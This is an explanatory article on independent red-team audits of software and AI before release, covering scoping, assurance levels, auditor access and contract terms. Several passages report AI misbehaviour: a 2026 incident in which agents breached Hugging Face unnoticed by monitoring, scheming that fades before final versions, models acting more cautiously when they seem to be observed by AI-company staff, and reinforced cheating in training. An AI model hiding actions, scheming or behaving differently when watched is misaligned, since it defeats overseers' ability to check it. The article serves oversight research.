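# Independent red-team audits of commercial software before release

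## What an outside audit before release is

An outside audit before release is an examination of software by people from outside the company that develops or sells it. They check the company's claims about the product and test it against stated criteria, with access to information that the public does not have. The auditor may be one person, a firm or a panel. Auditors examine the product's internals and usually also red-team it, which means deliberately trying to make it fail or cause harm, as an attacker or a careless user might. Red teaming is a method, and a company can do a lot of it without having an audit.

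Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, divide an audit into verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's claim that its product deletes customer records after thirty days. Evaluation measures what a system, or the organisation behind it, is like. To evaluate whether a product is safe enough for a hospital, for example, an auditor needs a standard to judge it against. The paper concerns "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best, but the distinction applies to any software.

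### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a company plans to sell an AI assistant that reads a customer's email and drafts or sends replies. Some months before the launch, the company and an audit firm agree on a scope, the written list of products, harms and questions that the audit covers. In this case, the scope includes the version of the assistant, the danger that a stranger's message could trick the assistant into forwarding private mail, and the company's claim that no message leaves without the customer's consent. Under a confidentiality agreement, the auditors get the source code, the design documents, a test copy of the product and time with the engineers. Code reviewers trace every route by which the program can send a message and look for one that skips the consent check. Meanwhile, a red team sends the assistant hundreds of emails with hidden instructions and records what happens.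 The auditors then write a draft report. The company may correct factual errors in it but may not change the conclusions. The company fixes what it can, and the auditors repeat the attacks that worked, with variations, because a fix may stop only one wording of an attack. The full report goes to the company's board and perhaps to a regulator, and the public gets a shorter version without the secrets. Then somebody, usually the company, decides whether to sell the product, delay it or sell it with some features switched off.

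Real audits are less clear-cut. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a pilot risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote in 2025. Anthropic gave the reviewers existing internal documents, written answers to their questions and interviews with key employees. METR also used capability measurements it had made earlier for other purposes. The review examined the company's own account of its risks rather than a product about to go on sale, but Brundage and colleagues count it among the first audits to reach the lowest of their four assurance levels, which grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves.

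### Why code review is not enough for AI

Source code is the text programmers write, in a language other programmers can read. A compiler turns it into a compiled program, a series of machine instructions that a computer can run but that people can read only slowly and with special tools. Customers usually get the compiled program, or just access to one on the company's servers, while the company keeps the source code. The source code of an ordinary program largely determines what the program will do, so a patient reviewer can in principle find faults by reading it.

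An AI model, by contrast, consists mainly of weights, which Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, describes as numerical parameters that take shape during training. Training software runs the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusts the weights slightly each time to bring the outputs closer to what the company wants. The code that runs the finished model can be short because it mostly multiplies and adds. No programmer wrote a line that makes the model refuse to explain how to make a poison, so a reviewer has no such line to check.

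In an AI product, code review still covers the software around the model, which determines who can log in, what the product records, which filters screen requests, and which files and accounts the model can reach. To learn about the model itself, auditors have to test it in different situations, and they see only the cases they try. According to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), tests that reliably measure what assessors want to measure are notoriously hard to build. A model's behaviour can also change depending on who seems to be using it. Krywko reports an experiment in which researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, kept the tasks the same and varied only the user's identity. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be an employee of an AI company. The effects were small on average,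 but they are a problem for auditors, who may look much like that employee to the model.

### How an audit differs from other checks

In-house testers know the product best and can see all of it, but they answer to the company that makes it. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early so that a product can launch on time. They cite Boeing's 737 MAX, where self-certification went too far and commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. Outsiders also find problems that insiders miss. Before several AI releases, government testers in Britain and the United States identified safety problems that the developers then fixed.

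Penetration testing is closer to an audit. The glossary entry on *penetration testing* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes assessors who try to get around a system's security features, sometimes using its source code and manuals, and who often combine several small weaknesses into one large one. They test whether somebody can break in. A penetration tester might show that a thief could read the email assistant's stored passwords, but would have no reason to check whether the assistant gives its owner dangerous medical advice. The client also usually keeps the report. In computer security, a "red team exercise" is broader than a penetration test. The security vendor BreachLock cites a NIST definition under which the attackers simulate a real adversary against a whole organisation, and may telephone or email its staff under false pretences.

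In a bug bounty, a company pays only those who report a flaw, and anyone can take part. Many people look for as long as the offer stands, but none of them agrees to examine every part of the product. If no reports arrive, the product may be sound, the reward may be too low, or the hunters may have looked elsewhere. An auditor with an agreed scope has to account for the parts where they found no flaws.

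Certification of a management system, for example under the information-security standard ISO/IEC 27001, checks that a company follows procedures for assessing its risks, assigning responsibilities and reviewing its own work. A company can do all of that and still ship a dangerous product. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* contrasts an audit of a company's paperwork with an independent crash test of the product. The contrast supports Fathom's campaign for a market of licensed testers, but it is slightly overstated. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the organisation as well as the product, arguing that harm can come from a system that the company uses only internally, or from a poor decision about a system that tested well. A good audit before release may therefore include some of a certifier's work, but a certificate alone cannot replace testing the product.

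Academics, journalists and hobbyists also test products that are already on sale. They choose their own questions and publish what they like, and no company can delay them. But they start when customers are already exposed to the risk, and they have only the access any user has, so it is hard for them to tell under what conditions a company ran its own published tests, or whether it softened or withheld bad results.

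### The parties and what each wants

The company wants to find faults while they are cheap to fix, and to have something to show buyers, insurers and, if things go wrong, a court. It may also need outside expertise. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sees particular value in outside testers for highly specialised or classified subjects, where a developer may have neither the data nor the experts. The company does not want a leak, a missed launch date or a damning headline.

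The auditor wants enough access to reach a conclusion, freedom to state it, and further work. These aims conflict when the company controls both the access and the fee. Financial auditors have faced the same problem. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose accounts turned out to be false after auditors had approved them, as a warning about auditors who earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They therefore call for an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a careless firm's accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US listed companies.

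A regulator wants to know whether the product meets the rules, preferably without hiring and keeping the specialists needed to check. Fathom would have three separate parties build the product, test it and set the standards. That would give the regulator a role it can manage, but only if it knows enough to recognize a bad audit.

An audit also matters to the public, including people who will never buy the product but may be harmed by it. Buyers, insurers and investors have some power to demand an audit. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, describes how insurers could make one a condition of cover. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), insurers currently have no trusted outside basis for judging the catastrophic risks of AI. People without a contract have less leverage, and an audit scheme can fail to protect them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's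 *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that a badly built system could protect AI companies more than people. It gives the example of a 2021 New York City law on audits of AI hiring tools, whose scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' practices much.

### Secrecy and public proof

An auditor could best convince a sceptic by publishing the evidence, such as the flaw in the code, the exact prompts that defeated a safeguard, or the training records. But the company often has good reason to withhold this evidence, because a working attack would help other attackers and competitors would want the code and the training methods. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives both reasons for not publishing everything, and proposes instead that outside evaluators see the material and then share evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks. Brundage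 and colleagues likewise hold that many details relevant to safety are legitimately confidential, and that most readers could not interpret them. The public therefore has to rely on someone who has seen the confidential material.

In November 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) showed how much readers lose when an auditor can't publish its evidence. The assessment concerned the company's research rather than a product awaiting release, but the problem is the same. METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them, on the ground that it could help other developers move faster. METR had secured the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence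 it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know where evidence is missing. Yet much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, and they have no means of checking that judgement.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks outside evaluators have valuable work to do but objects to the current enthusiasm for auditing AI. She notes that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that somebody could cleanly verify or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might escape human control. She argues that standards will not develop while everyone depends on opaque judgement. The comparison with accountancy supports her, since an accountant's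 opinion carries weight partly because company accounts follow a common form and other accountants know what the work involved. An auditor's word therefore seems a reasonable substitute for the evidence on a narrow claim, such as that the consent check runs before every message, but a much weaker one on a broad claim, such as that a model is safe to release, until the field agrees on methods.

Auditors can publish their criteria while keeping their evidence secret. They may have to hide the exact test questions, or a company could train its product to pass them, but publishing the list of harms under test and the threshold for failure reveals no trade secrets. Governments do not always allow this. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported in August that the US administration had no plans to publish its framework for vetting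 frontier models before release, and that only a select group of companies would know the details.

### From product laboratories to AI

Independent product testing is old. Underwriters Laboratories built a business certifying goods for companies whose customers avoided anything without a trusted mark, and independent laboratories still test the batteries in vacuum cleaners, an example Miles Brundage gave to Kahn. Governments have often made such checks mandatory after people died. The United States required approval of medicines before sale only after a 1937 drug disaster killed more than 100 people, though aviation leaders backed federal safety rules in 1926 because they thought their industry could not grow without them. Outside audits before release borrow from software security the habit of attacking a product instead of working through a checklist. They also borrow from financial auditing,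 in which a company opens confidential records to an outsider who then publishes an opinion.

The AI industry adopted these practices piecemeal, and its outside testers at first avoided the word "audit". *Clarifying METR's auditing role* stated that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything. According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside evaluators still had only black-box access in December 2025, meaning they could give a model inputs and see its outputs. They also tested once instead of following the product as it changed.

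Demand for outside audits rose quickly in 2026. In May, several leading developers agreed to give a US government testing centre access to their models before release, according to the consultancy EY. Over the summer, AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, caused a series of security incidents. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, covered further hacks and OpenAI's account of how agents had coordinated during one of the incidents, at the AI company Hugging Face. Calls for outside verification followed, which Cotra links to these incidents and to the accelerating pace of AI progress. By December, six companies had promised in a voluntary accord with the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, notes that the auditors have no deadline for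 finishing. There is also no agreed standard for what a rigorous AI audit involves, as Krywko pointed out in September, so each company and its auditor must write the terms themselves.

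## Setting the scope and terms of an audit

Before testing begins, the company and the auditor have to agree on what the auditor will look for and what the auditor may do to find it. A company can use these terms to get a clean report on a dangerous product without lying, either by leaving the dangerous part out of the scope or by allowing too little time to reach it.

### From possible harms to testable claims

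In an invented example, a pharmacy chain plans to add an AI assistant to its app that will answer customers' questions about their medicines and order prescription refills. The chain buys the model from an AI developer and builds the rest itself, including the instructions to the model, the filters and the link to the refill system.

The scope starts from a list of the people the assistant could hurt, and how. A customer might take two medicines that are dangerous together because the assistant said it was fine. Another might get tablets of the wrong strength, or miss a week of insulin because an order failed without warning. Someone in despair might ask how many pills would be fatal and get an answer. Some people at risk never open the app, such as a woman whose former husband uses it to find out what she is taking. Pharmacists, complaint handlers and patients will think of cases that the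 engineers miss, so the chain should ask them early.

A ready-made set of categories helps to find gaps in the list. Brundage and colleagues propose four for frontier AI: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, information security failures, and harms that arise from people's interactions with the system, such as emotional dependence or encouragement to self-harm. They compared these with the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and found that the categories covered every incident except those that involved narrower systems, such as self-driving cars, or did no very significant harm. A company that copies its scope from the law may miss some of these risks because, according to the same paper, California's and New York's frontier AI statutes do not cover harms like dependence at all.

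No audit can test everything, so the parties rank the harms. They commonly grade each one for severity and likelihood and multiply the grades. On a scale of one to four, a wrong dose of a blood thinner might get four for severity and two for likelihood, for a score of eight. This method works badly at the extremes. If wrong opening hours get one for severity and four for likelihood, and a fatal dose suggested to a suicidal customer gets four and one, the two harms tie. The likelihood grade is also largely a guess before testing, often made by the company. It is safer to keep every harm of the highest severity in the scope and use the scores only to divide the remaining time.

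Each harm that stays on the list then becomes a claim that a test could show to be false. "The assistant is safe for patients" is too vague for that. "Every refill matches a current prescription" will do, since a single wrong order refutes it. The claim also needs a pass criterion, which says how much evidence is enough. The pharmacy's scope might read:

1. The audit covers version 1.0 of the assistant as customers will use it, including the model, the instructions, the filters and the link to the refill system.
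2. Every refill matches a current prescription in drug, strength and quantity. To pass, code reviewers must find no way round the program that compares the two, and 3,000 test orders must produce no mismatch.
3. The assistant warns customers who ask about a dangerous combination of medicines, or passes them to a pharmacist. To pass, it must do so in at least 990 of 1,000 test conversations and never call such a combination safe.
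4. Nobody can use the assistant to see another customer's medicines, or to get a controlled drug early or at a new address. To pass, it must withstand four skilled attackers for ten working days.
5. A customer who mentions suicide or an overdose gets an emergency number and a human being, and never a lethal dose. To pass, the assistant must get this right in all of 300 test conversations.
6. The audit leaves out the delivery service, the model developer's own security and any long-term effect on pharmacists' skills.

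The 3,000 orders in line 2 are based on the chance that every test comes out right. If the assistant gets a fraction *p* of orders wrong, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* independent tests, or about 5% with an error rate of one in 1,000 and 3,000 tests. A clean run therefore makes an error rate that high or higher unlikely, provided the test orders resemble real ones. But a chain that handles 10,000 refills a day could still send out several wrong ones daily, so the criterion also requires an ordinary program, whose code reviewers can read, to check each order. The criterion in line 4 is the amount of effort the assistant has to withstand, rather than a failure rate, because a thief who finds one request that works will send it again.

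Brundage and colleagues recommend fixing the questions, measures and criteria before anyone knows the results, as scientists do when they pre-register a study. If the assistant gives the right warning in 970 of 1,000 conversations, it fails under line 3. Without line 3, the product team may well argue a week before the launch that 97% is a good score.

The paper would also have auditors set the measures and criteria themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a more modest role, in which outside assessments confirm or add evidence for claims about critical safety capabilities and safeguards. If the company writes the claims, it can choose ones it already knows the audit will confirm. But without an agreed standard, the company and the auditors will probably have to negotiate the criteria. The pharmacy's auditors have an easier task, at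 least on the medical questions, because they can ask pharmacists which drug combinations are dangerous.

### Component, product or company

An auditor can examine a single component (such as the model), the product as customers get it, or the company behind it. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the company, because an accurate finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. They call this an abstraction error and describe four ways it can happen.

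Portfolio blindness means auditing the most visible or best-behaved system while a riskier one goes unexamined. The pharmacy chain might submit its customer app and not mention the version for shop staff, which can override quantity limits. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the incident was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. An audit limited to products awaiting release would have missed that model.

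Configuration drift occurs when the settings or tools around a model change but the model itself does not. Suppose an assistant passes its audit in March, and in April the company relaxes a filter that customers found annoying or lets the assistant search the web. The audit report no longer describes the product customers use. The same problem arises if auditors test a copy with different settings from the one on sale.

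Parts that are safe on their own can also be unsafe together, which the paper calls non-compositional safety. The assistant's designers might assume that the app has confirmed who the customer is, while the app's designers assume that the assistant will ask before ordering anything. A stranger with a borrowed phone could then get the drugs even though both parts work as intended. Conversely, strong controls can keep a worrying model fairly safe, so a test of the model alone would overstate the danger.

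Boundary mismatch is a security problem in which some parts of a system are well protected and others are not. The chain's app may have strict logins while the marketing department keeps transcripts of every conversation on a badly protected server. Similarly, an AI developer may guard its public service well but its model weights poorly, and a thief with the weights can run the model without the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

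The paper therefore recommends that auditors of a frontier developer examine its computing hardware and decision-making as well as its models. Gaps in the records of computer use, for example, could point to an undisclosed training run. METR reached a similar view after trying company-wide assessments. For risks from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) calls periodic assessment of a company much more promising than judging a single model at its public release.

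Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, also wants outside auditors to examine intermediate versions of a model, its training data and how the developer responded to warning signs. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), Apollo expects signs of scheming to peak partway through training and then disappear from view before the final version, which is the one everybody tests. The assessments could run during training without delaying a release. Apollo intends to carry them out itself, so it would benefit from demand for them, but more testing of the finished model would not address its concern.

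Most software companies do not need a company-wide audit. The case for one rests on developers that keep many unreleased models and use them internally, which a pharmacy chain does not do. For ordinary products, a workable rule is to include everything that could make the claim being audited false. For the pharmacy's refills, that means the model, the program that checks orders, the refill system and the procedure staff use to change any of these. The auditors may not be able to examine all of it. The chain does not own the model and can't show them how the developer trained it, so they have to state in their report where they relied on the developer's word.

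### Four levels of assurance

Two audits with the same scope can deserve very different amounts of trust. Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to grade how much trust an audit deserves. In the table, grey-box access means the auditor sees some internal information, and white-box access means the auditor can inspect everything inside the system.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | What it can detect | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
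|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Inputs and outputs of several versions of the model, with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | The auditor's own tests for dangerous abilities; limited red teaming; interviews with key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; basic failures of safeguards; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Achievable now |
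| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of decisions and past incidents | Repeating some of the company's tests; extensive red teaming; checking that the audited model is the one in use | Carelessness; hand-picked favourable results; practice that departs from policy | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process, decision or relevant employee | Continuous automated monitoring; review of major decisions as they happen | Most concealment; large training runs that the company did not disclose | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
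| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records of all computing; full access for several separately chosen teams | Hardware checks; unannounced inspections; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, the auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it. They might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. They could easily miss an ability that takes skill to draw out, or a second system that nobody mentioned. According to the paper, some other professions would not call this an audit. At AAL-2, the auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and could report that they repeated the company's tests and that managers followed the release procedure. They still assume that the parts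 they sampled are typical and that the company is not trying to deceive them.

AAL-3 drops most of that trust, but the auditors still assume that their monitoring works and that at least one of them is honest and competent. AAL-4 draws on methods for verifying arms control treaties. It should satisfy even a party that expects cheating, such as a rival government. The only remaining risks would be evasion techniques and technical weaknesses that nobody yet knows about.

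The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Its very uncertain cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the higher levels. The pharmacy chain could hardly justify the highest of these costs, but it can still follow the paper in stating how much confidence the conclusions deserve. Many of the chain's claims also concern ordinary code, which is cheaper to check.

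Each level of the scale combines time, access and methods, but auditors may get a lot of one and little of another. A team with full access for a week, for example, does not fit any level. A report should therefore state the time, access and methods the auditors had, as well as the grade.

### Progress since January 2026

In February 2026 METR began a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that developers use inside their own companies. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, and a wide range of non-public information on how they used and monitored AI. Because access was not limited to products on sale, the assessment could cover models that an audit of those products alone would miss.

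In May, METR (2026) published a review of only one section of Anthropic's February risk report, which covered the danger that the company's models could automate research and development. METR promised to publish another review if Anthropic changed the public version in ways that affected METR's opinions. A narrow scope does little harm when the auditor states it this plainly and says what would make the conclusions outdated.

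In August, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, tried out a way to protect secrets during a test. It ran confidential test questions on a Google model without showing Google the questions or seeing the model's weights. The trial used hardware checks of a kind AAL-4 requires, but on a small model that fitted on one chip. MINT Research reports that the parties could not inspect all the code, and that Google's own services helped to verify the set-up. AVERI gave Google a confidential report and published no safety score, so the trial is evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

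Then in October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture. According to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), six researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. This is closer to the continuing oversight of AAL-3 than a few weeks of testing would be. But AAL-3 also gives auditors the authority to examine any system or decision, which few employees have.

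Together, these projects have tried many elements of AAL-2 and a few from higher levels, but they have not yet produced a procedure that another auditor could follow from start to finish. The forecast of AAL-2 by mid-2026 looks roughly right about access to information but too optimistic about standard methods.

### Terms that decide what an audit can find

A contract can prevent auditors from doing the work set out in the scope. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators mostly work under individually negotiated, confidential contracts. A company can therefore easily look for an auditor who will accept weak terms, and outsiders would have difficulty noticing. The AI Evaluator Forum has drawn up a baseline standard, AEF-1, for drafting these contracts.

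Auditors need time to design their tests, run them and make sense of the results, and the company needs time to fix what they find. If the contract ties the end date to the launch, every delay in delivering the test copy leaves the auditors less time. It is better to count the audit period from the day they have a working copy and all the agreed documents.

Auditors also need to interview staff, who can tell them how work done close to a deadline differs from the documented procedures. The pharmacy's auditors would want to meet the engineer who can switch off a filter and the pharmacist who deals with refills that went wrong. They should be able to choose whom they interview and speak to them without a manager in the room. Сизов reports that Anthropic, under its arrangement with METR, encourages employees to share information with the researchers as they would with colleagues who work on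 the same risks.

The right to widen the scope matters because some problems only become visible during the work. Suppose the pharmacy's auditors, while testing refills, notice that the assistant tells customers to stop taking a medicine when it is out of stock. None of the six lines covers this. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to investigate such problems, and warn that a narrow scope lets a company keep its promises in form only. This is in tension with their advice to fix the questions in advance. Auditors can do both by leaving the original claims and criteria unchanged and reporting the new finding separately, as something they came across and have tested less thoroughly. To use this right, they need reserve time in the budget, perhaps a fifth of the total.

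A company may have a good reason to refuse an auditor's request for access, such as a privacy law. According to the paper, auditors should draw an adverse inference when the company has no adequate reason. Its precedents are financial auditing standards, under which an accountant who can't get the necessary evidence qualifies the opinion or declines to give one. The contract should specify who settles disputes over access and how quickly, because otherwise a company can avoid granting access by prolonging the dispute until the launch.

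Companies differ widely in how much control they keep over what auditors publish. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let it test a version without the usual guardrails and read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. In its October arrangement with METR, Anthropic gave up any veto over publication, according to Сизов. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. An approval clause weakens a report even if the company changed nothing, because readers can't tell what the auditor chose not to write.

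The contract must also specify who can stop the work. Brundage and colleagues ask for written conditions under which a company may restrict or revoke access. Without them, a company that expects bad results could cancel the audit, and the public might never learn that it had begun. The parties could agree that the company may end the work only for a stated cause, such as a leak, and that the auditor may disclose that the audit ended early and when. Auditors also need the right to withdraw, and to disclose that they did, if the company withholds what it promised.

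### The terms of the Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how such terms work under pressure. It took place after an incident rather than before a release, but the investigators had to negotiate the same points. They published much of what they agreed in their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. None of the three took payment from OpenAI.

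On July 29 the auditors and OpenAI agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test they were taking contributed to their behaviour. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse, how well the safeguards worked, how far the intrusion went, and whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies were effective. OpenAI also chose the period to be examined, June 26 to July 13, although it has described related events before and after those dates.

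The plan allowed two days at OpenAI's offices, but the researchers spent six there, according to METR's copy of the report (METR, 2026). OpenAI invited them back on August 5 and 6 to clear up questions about the data, and again on August 15 and 16 to fill gaps they had pointed out. On the first two visits they had about 285 records of agents' work, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 records from a simpler and broader search. Wijk and colleagues say the return visits led them to significantly expand and revise their report. On the original timetable, their conclusions would have depended on a small selection of records made by the company under investigation.

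The investigators spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers and could request more data, but they could not search the company's systems themselves. They also could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said was unavailable to its own researchers too. Nobody could have read so much material in six days, so OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth roughly $400,000, for the analysis. But GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the incident. The investigators found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was studying, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

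OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. The investigators state that, except where their report notes otherwise, no redaction removed anything important to their conclusions. They changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after OpenAI's comments. They did not see OpenAI's own report before publication and had no mandate to confirm it.

A reader of OpenAI's report could easily miss that the three investigators had agreed not to examine the safeguards, because the report says that the outside assessment informed its analysis and that advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, helped validate key findings. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) recounts some of the report's most serious admissions, including that the company did not know about the breach until a week afterwards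 and that its monitoring had failed to raise the alarm. The public must rely on OpenAI's account and the work of advisers it engaged for an explanation of that failure, since it fell outside the investigators' agreed scope.

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites these terms as evidence that auditors' authority remains unresolved even after serious incidents. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* blamed OpenAI alone for the restrictions and asked for the same access and editorial independence that the US transport safety board has in crash investigations. The board can legally demand evidence, whereas these investigators needed an invitation.

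A quick, narrow inquiry can be useful. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a smaller one can establish basic facts sooner. The Hugging Face inquiry did so within a month, and its own investigators called it an excellent precedent. But a fuller inquiry needs to follow. MINT Research notes that, on the day the investigators published, OpenAI disclosed that complex cheating had increased during a training run behind the model responsible, and that training had then reinforced the behaviour. The investigators could not check this because their agreement excluded the training.

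## How much access auditors need

Even when an audit's scope is well drawn, auditors can find only the faults that their access lets them see. Companies and auditors have long disagreed about how much of a product outsiders need to see. Researchers have recently studied this by planting faults in AI models, or by simulating auditors, and varying what the auditors could see. The access auditors need depends mostly on the kind of fault.

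### Access to ordinary software

With black-box access, a tester uses the program as a customer would and compares the results with what should have happened. This catches an order that goes out in the wrong strength, or a page that shows one customer another's medicines, provided the tester takes the steps that cause the fault. Faults with an unusual trigger are much harder to find this way. Suppose a programmer left a master password of eight letters and digits in the login page of the pharmacy chain's app. A reviewer with the source code might spot the line in an afternoon, but a black-box tester who tried 1,000 passwords a second would need almost 7,000 years to get through all 62⁸ (about 218 trillion) possibilities.

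Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as logs or design documents. In a log, a tester can find faults that never appear on the screen, such as the app storing every password in readable form. Design documents help the tester decide where to attack first. With white-box access, the tester can read all the source code and so find the master password, a weak method of encryption or a route that skips a permission check. The tester still has to run the program, because some faults come from the settings of a particular server or appear only when thousands of people log in at once.

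### Access to AI models

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) applies these software-testing terms to AI. An auditor with grey-box access sees the model's replies and might also see the probability the model gave each word, or some of its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. The model computes activations in layers, each using the results of the one before, and the layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

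White-box access gives the auditor all the model's weights and activations. The auditor can also calculate gradients, which show how the output would shift if the input or a weight changed slightly, and fine-tune the model, which means training it further on new examples.

Black-box tests reveal a harmful answer if the tester finds a prompt that produces it, but they don't show which part of the product is responsible. If the pharmacy chain's AI assistant refuses to name a lethal dose, the model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the question before the model saw it. If the filter blocked it, the model might answer once the chain relaxes the filter. An auditor who can switch the filter off can test this by asking the question again.

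Gradients make the search for failures faster because they point towards inputs that are more likely to break the model. They work best on images. Text is harder because words can't change by tiny amounts. But Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as gradient searches on an openly available model, and the attackers then tried the results on the closed ones. An auditor without white-box access can do the same, though less directly.

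Fine-tuning reveals abilities that a developer has suppressed but not removed. In experiments that Casper and colleagues cite, training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid the safety measures in large language models. An auditor who wants to know what a thief could do with stolen weights therefore needs to fine-tune the model or direct the company in doing so.

Internal access could also, in principle, provide evidence that a fault is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might tell users what they want to hear about politics. Test conversations can only show that it did not do so in the cases tried. If the model's activations carried no trace of whether the user was liberal or conservative, the auditor would have much better reason to think the model could not adapt its answers this way. Casper and colleagues concede that the methods for reading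 activations are still imperfect.

### Records outside the product

Some faults are easier to find in a company's files than in its product. Casper and colleagues call access to these files "outside-the-box" access. It covers training data, source code, documentation, details of how customers use the system, and the results of the company's own tests.

Training data can contain material that no test of the finished model would reliably reveal. Researchers who searched widely used datasets found sexual images of children that others had overlooked. Auditors can also check the data for questions from a public test, since a high score on that test means little if the model was trained on them. An auditor of the pharmacy's assistant would want the logs of a trial run, to see what customers ask, and the file of complaints and near misses, to see which faults the chain already knew about and how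 it responded. Interviews help explain gaps in the files, such as why a planned test never took place.

These records also save time. Developers may have spent weeks or months working out the settings needed to fine-tune a large model well, so an auditor with the weights but not the documentation could spend most of the audit on preparation. The drawback is that the company wrote or selected most of the records. In the Hugging Face inquiry, for example, OpenAI picked the first set. Auditors should check the files against the product's behavior and ask how the company chose what it handed over.

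### The dispute over black-box audits

As of 2024, the known outside audits of leading AI systems had relied on black-box access and a few documents. Casper and colleagues argued that year that this was not enough for a rigorous audit. A model accepts so many inputs that testers have to guess which ones matter, and they miss failures with rare triggers. A developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them and leave the underlying flaw in place. Testers who find a failure learn little about its cause.

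Within weeks, the working auditor mathbabe replied in *Black box auditing is fine* (2024) that an audit should decide whether a system is harming people, and that engineers should find the cause. An auditor whom the company also paid to fix faults would have a conflict of interest. As for guesswork, mathbabe uses all the historical data available, which shows how the system treated real people, rather than inventing inputs. Both sides had a professional interest in the question, since mathbabe's company does black-box audits and some of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from deeper access.

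mathbabe's method suits a hiring or insurance system that has made thousands of decisions. Before a release there may be no such history, apart from a trial or an earlier version. Historical data from the company is also a non-public record, so these audits already go beyond black-box access as Casper and colleagues define it. And the cause matters more before a launch than mathbabe allows, since someone has to judge whether a late fix removed the fault or only the example that the auditors found.

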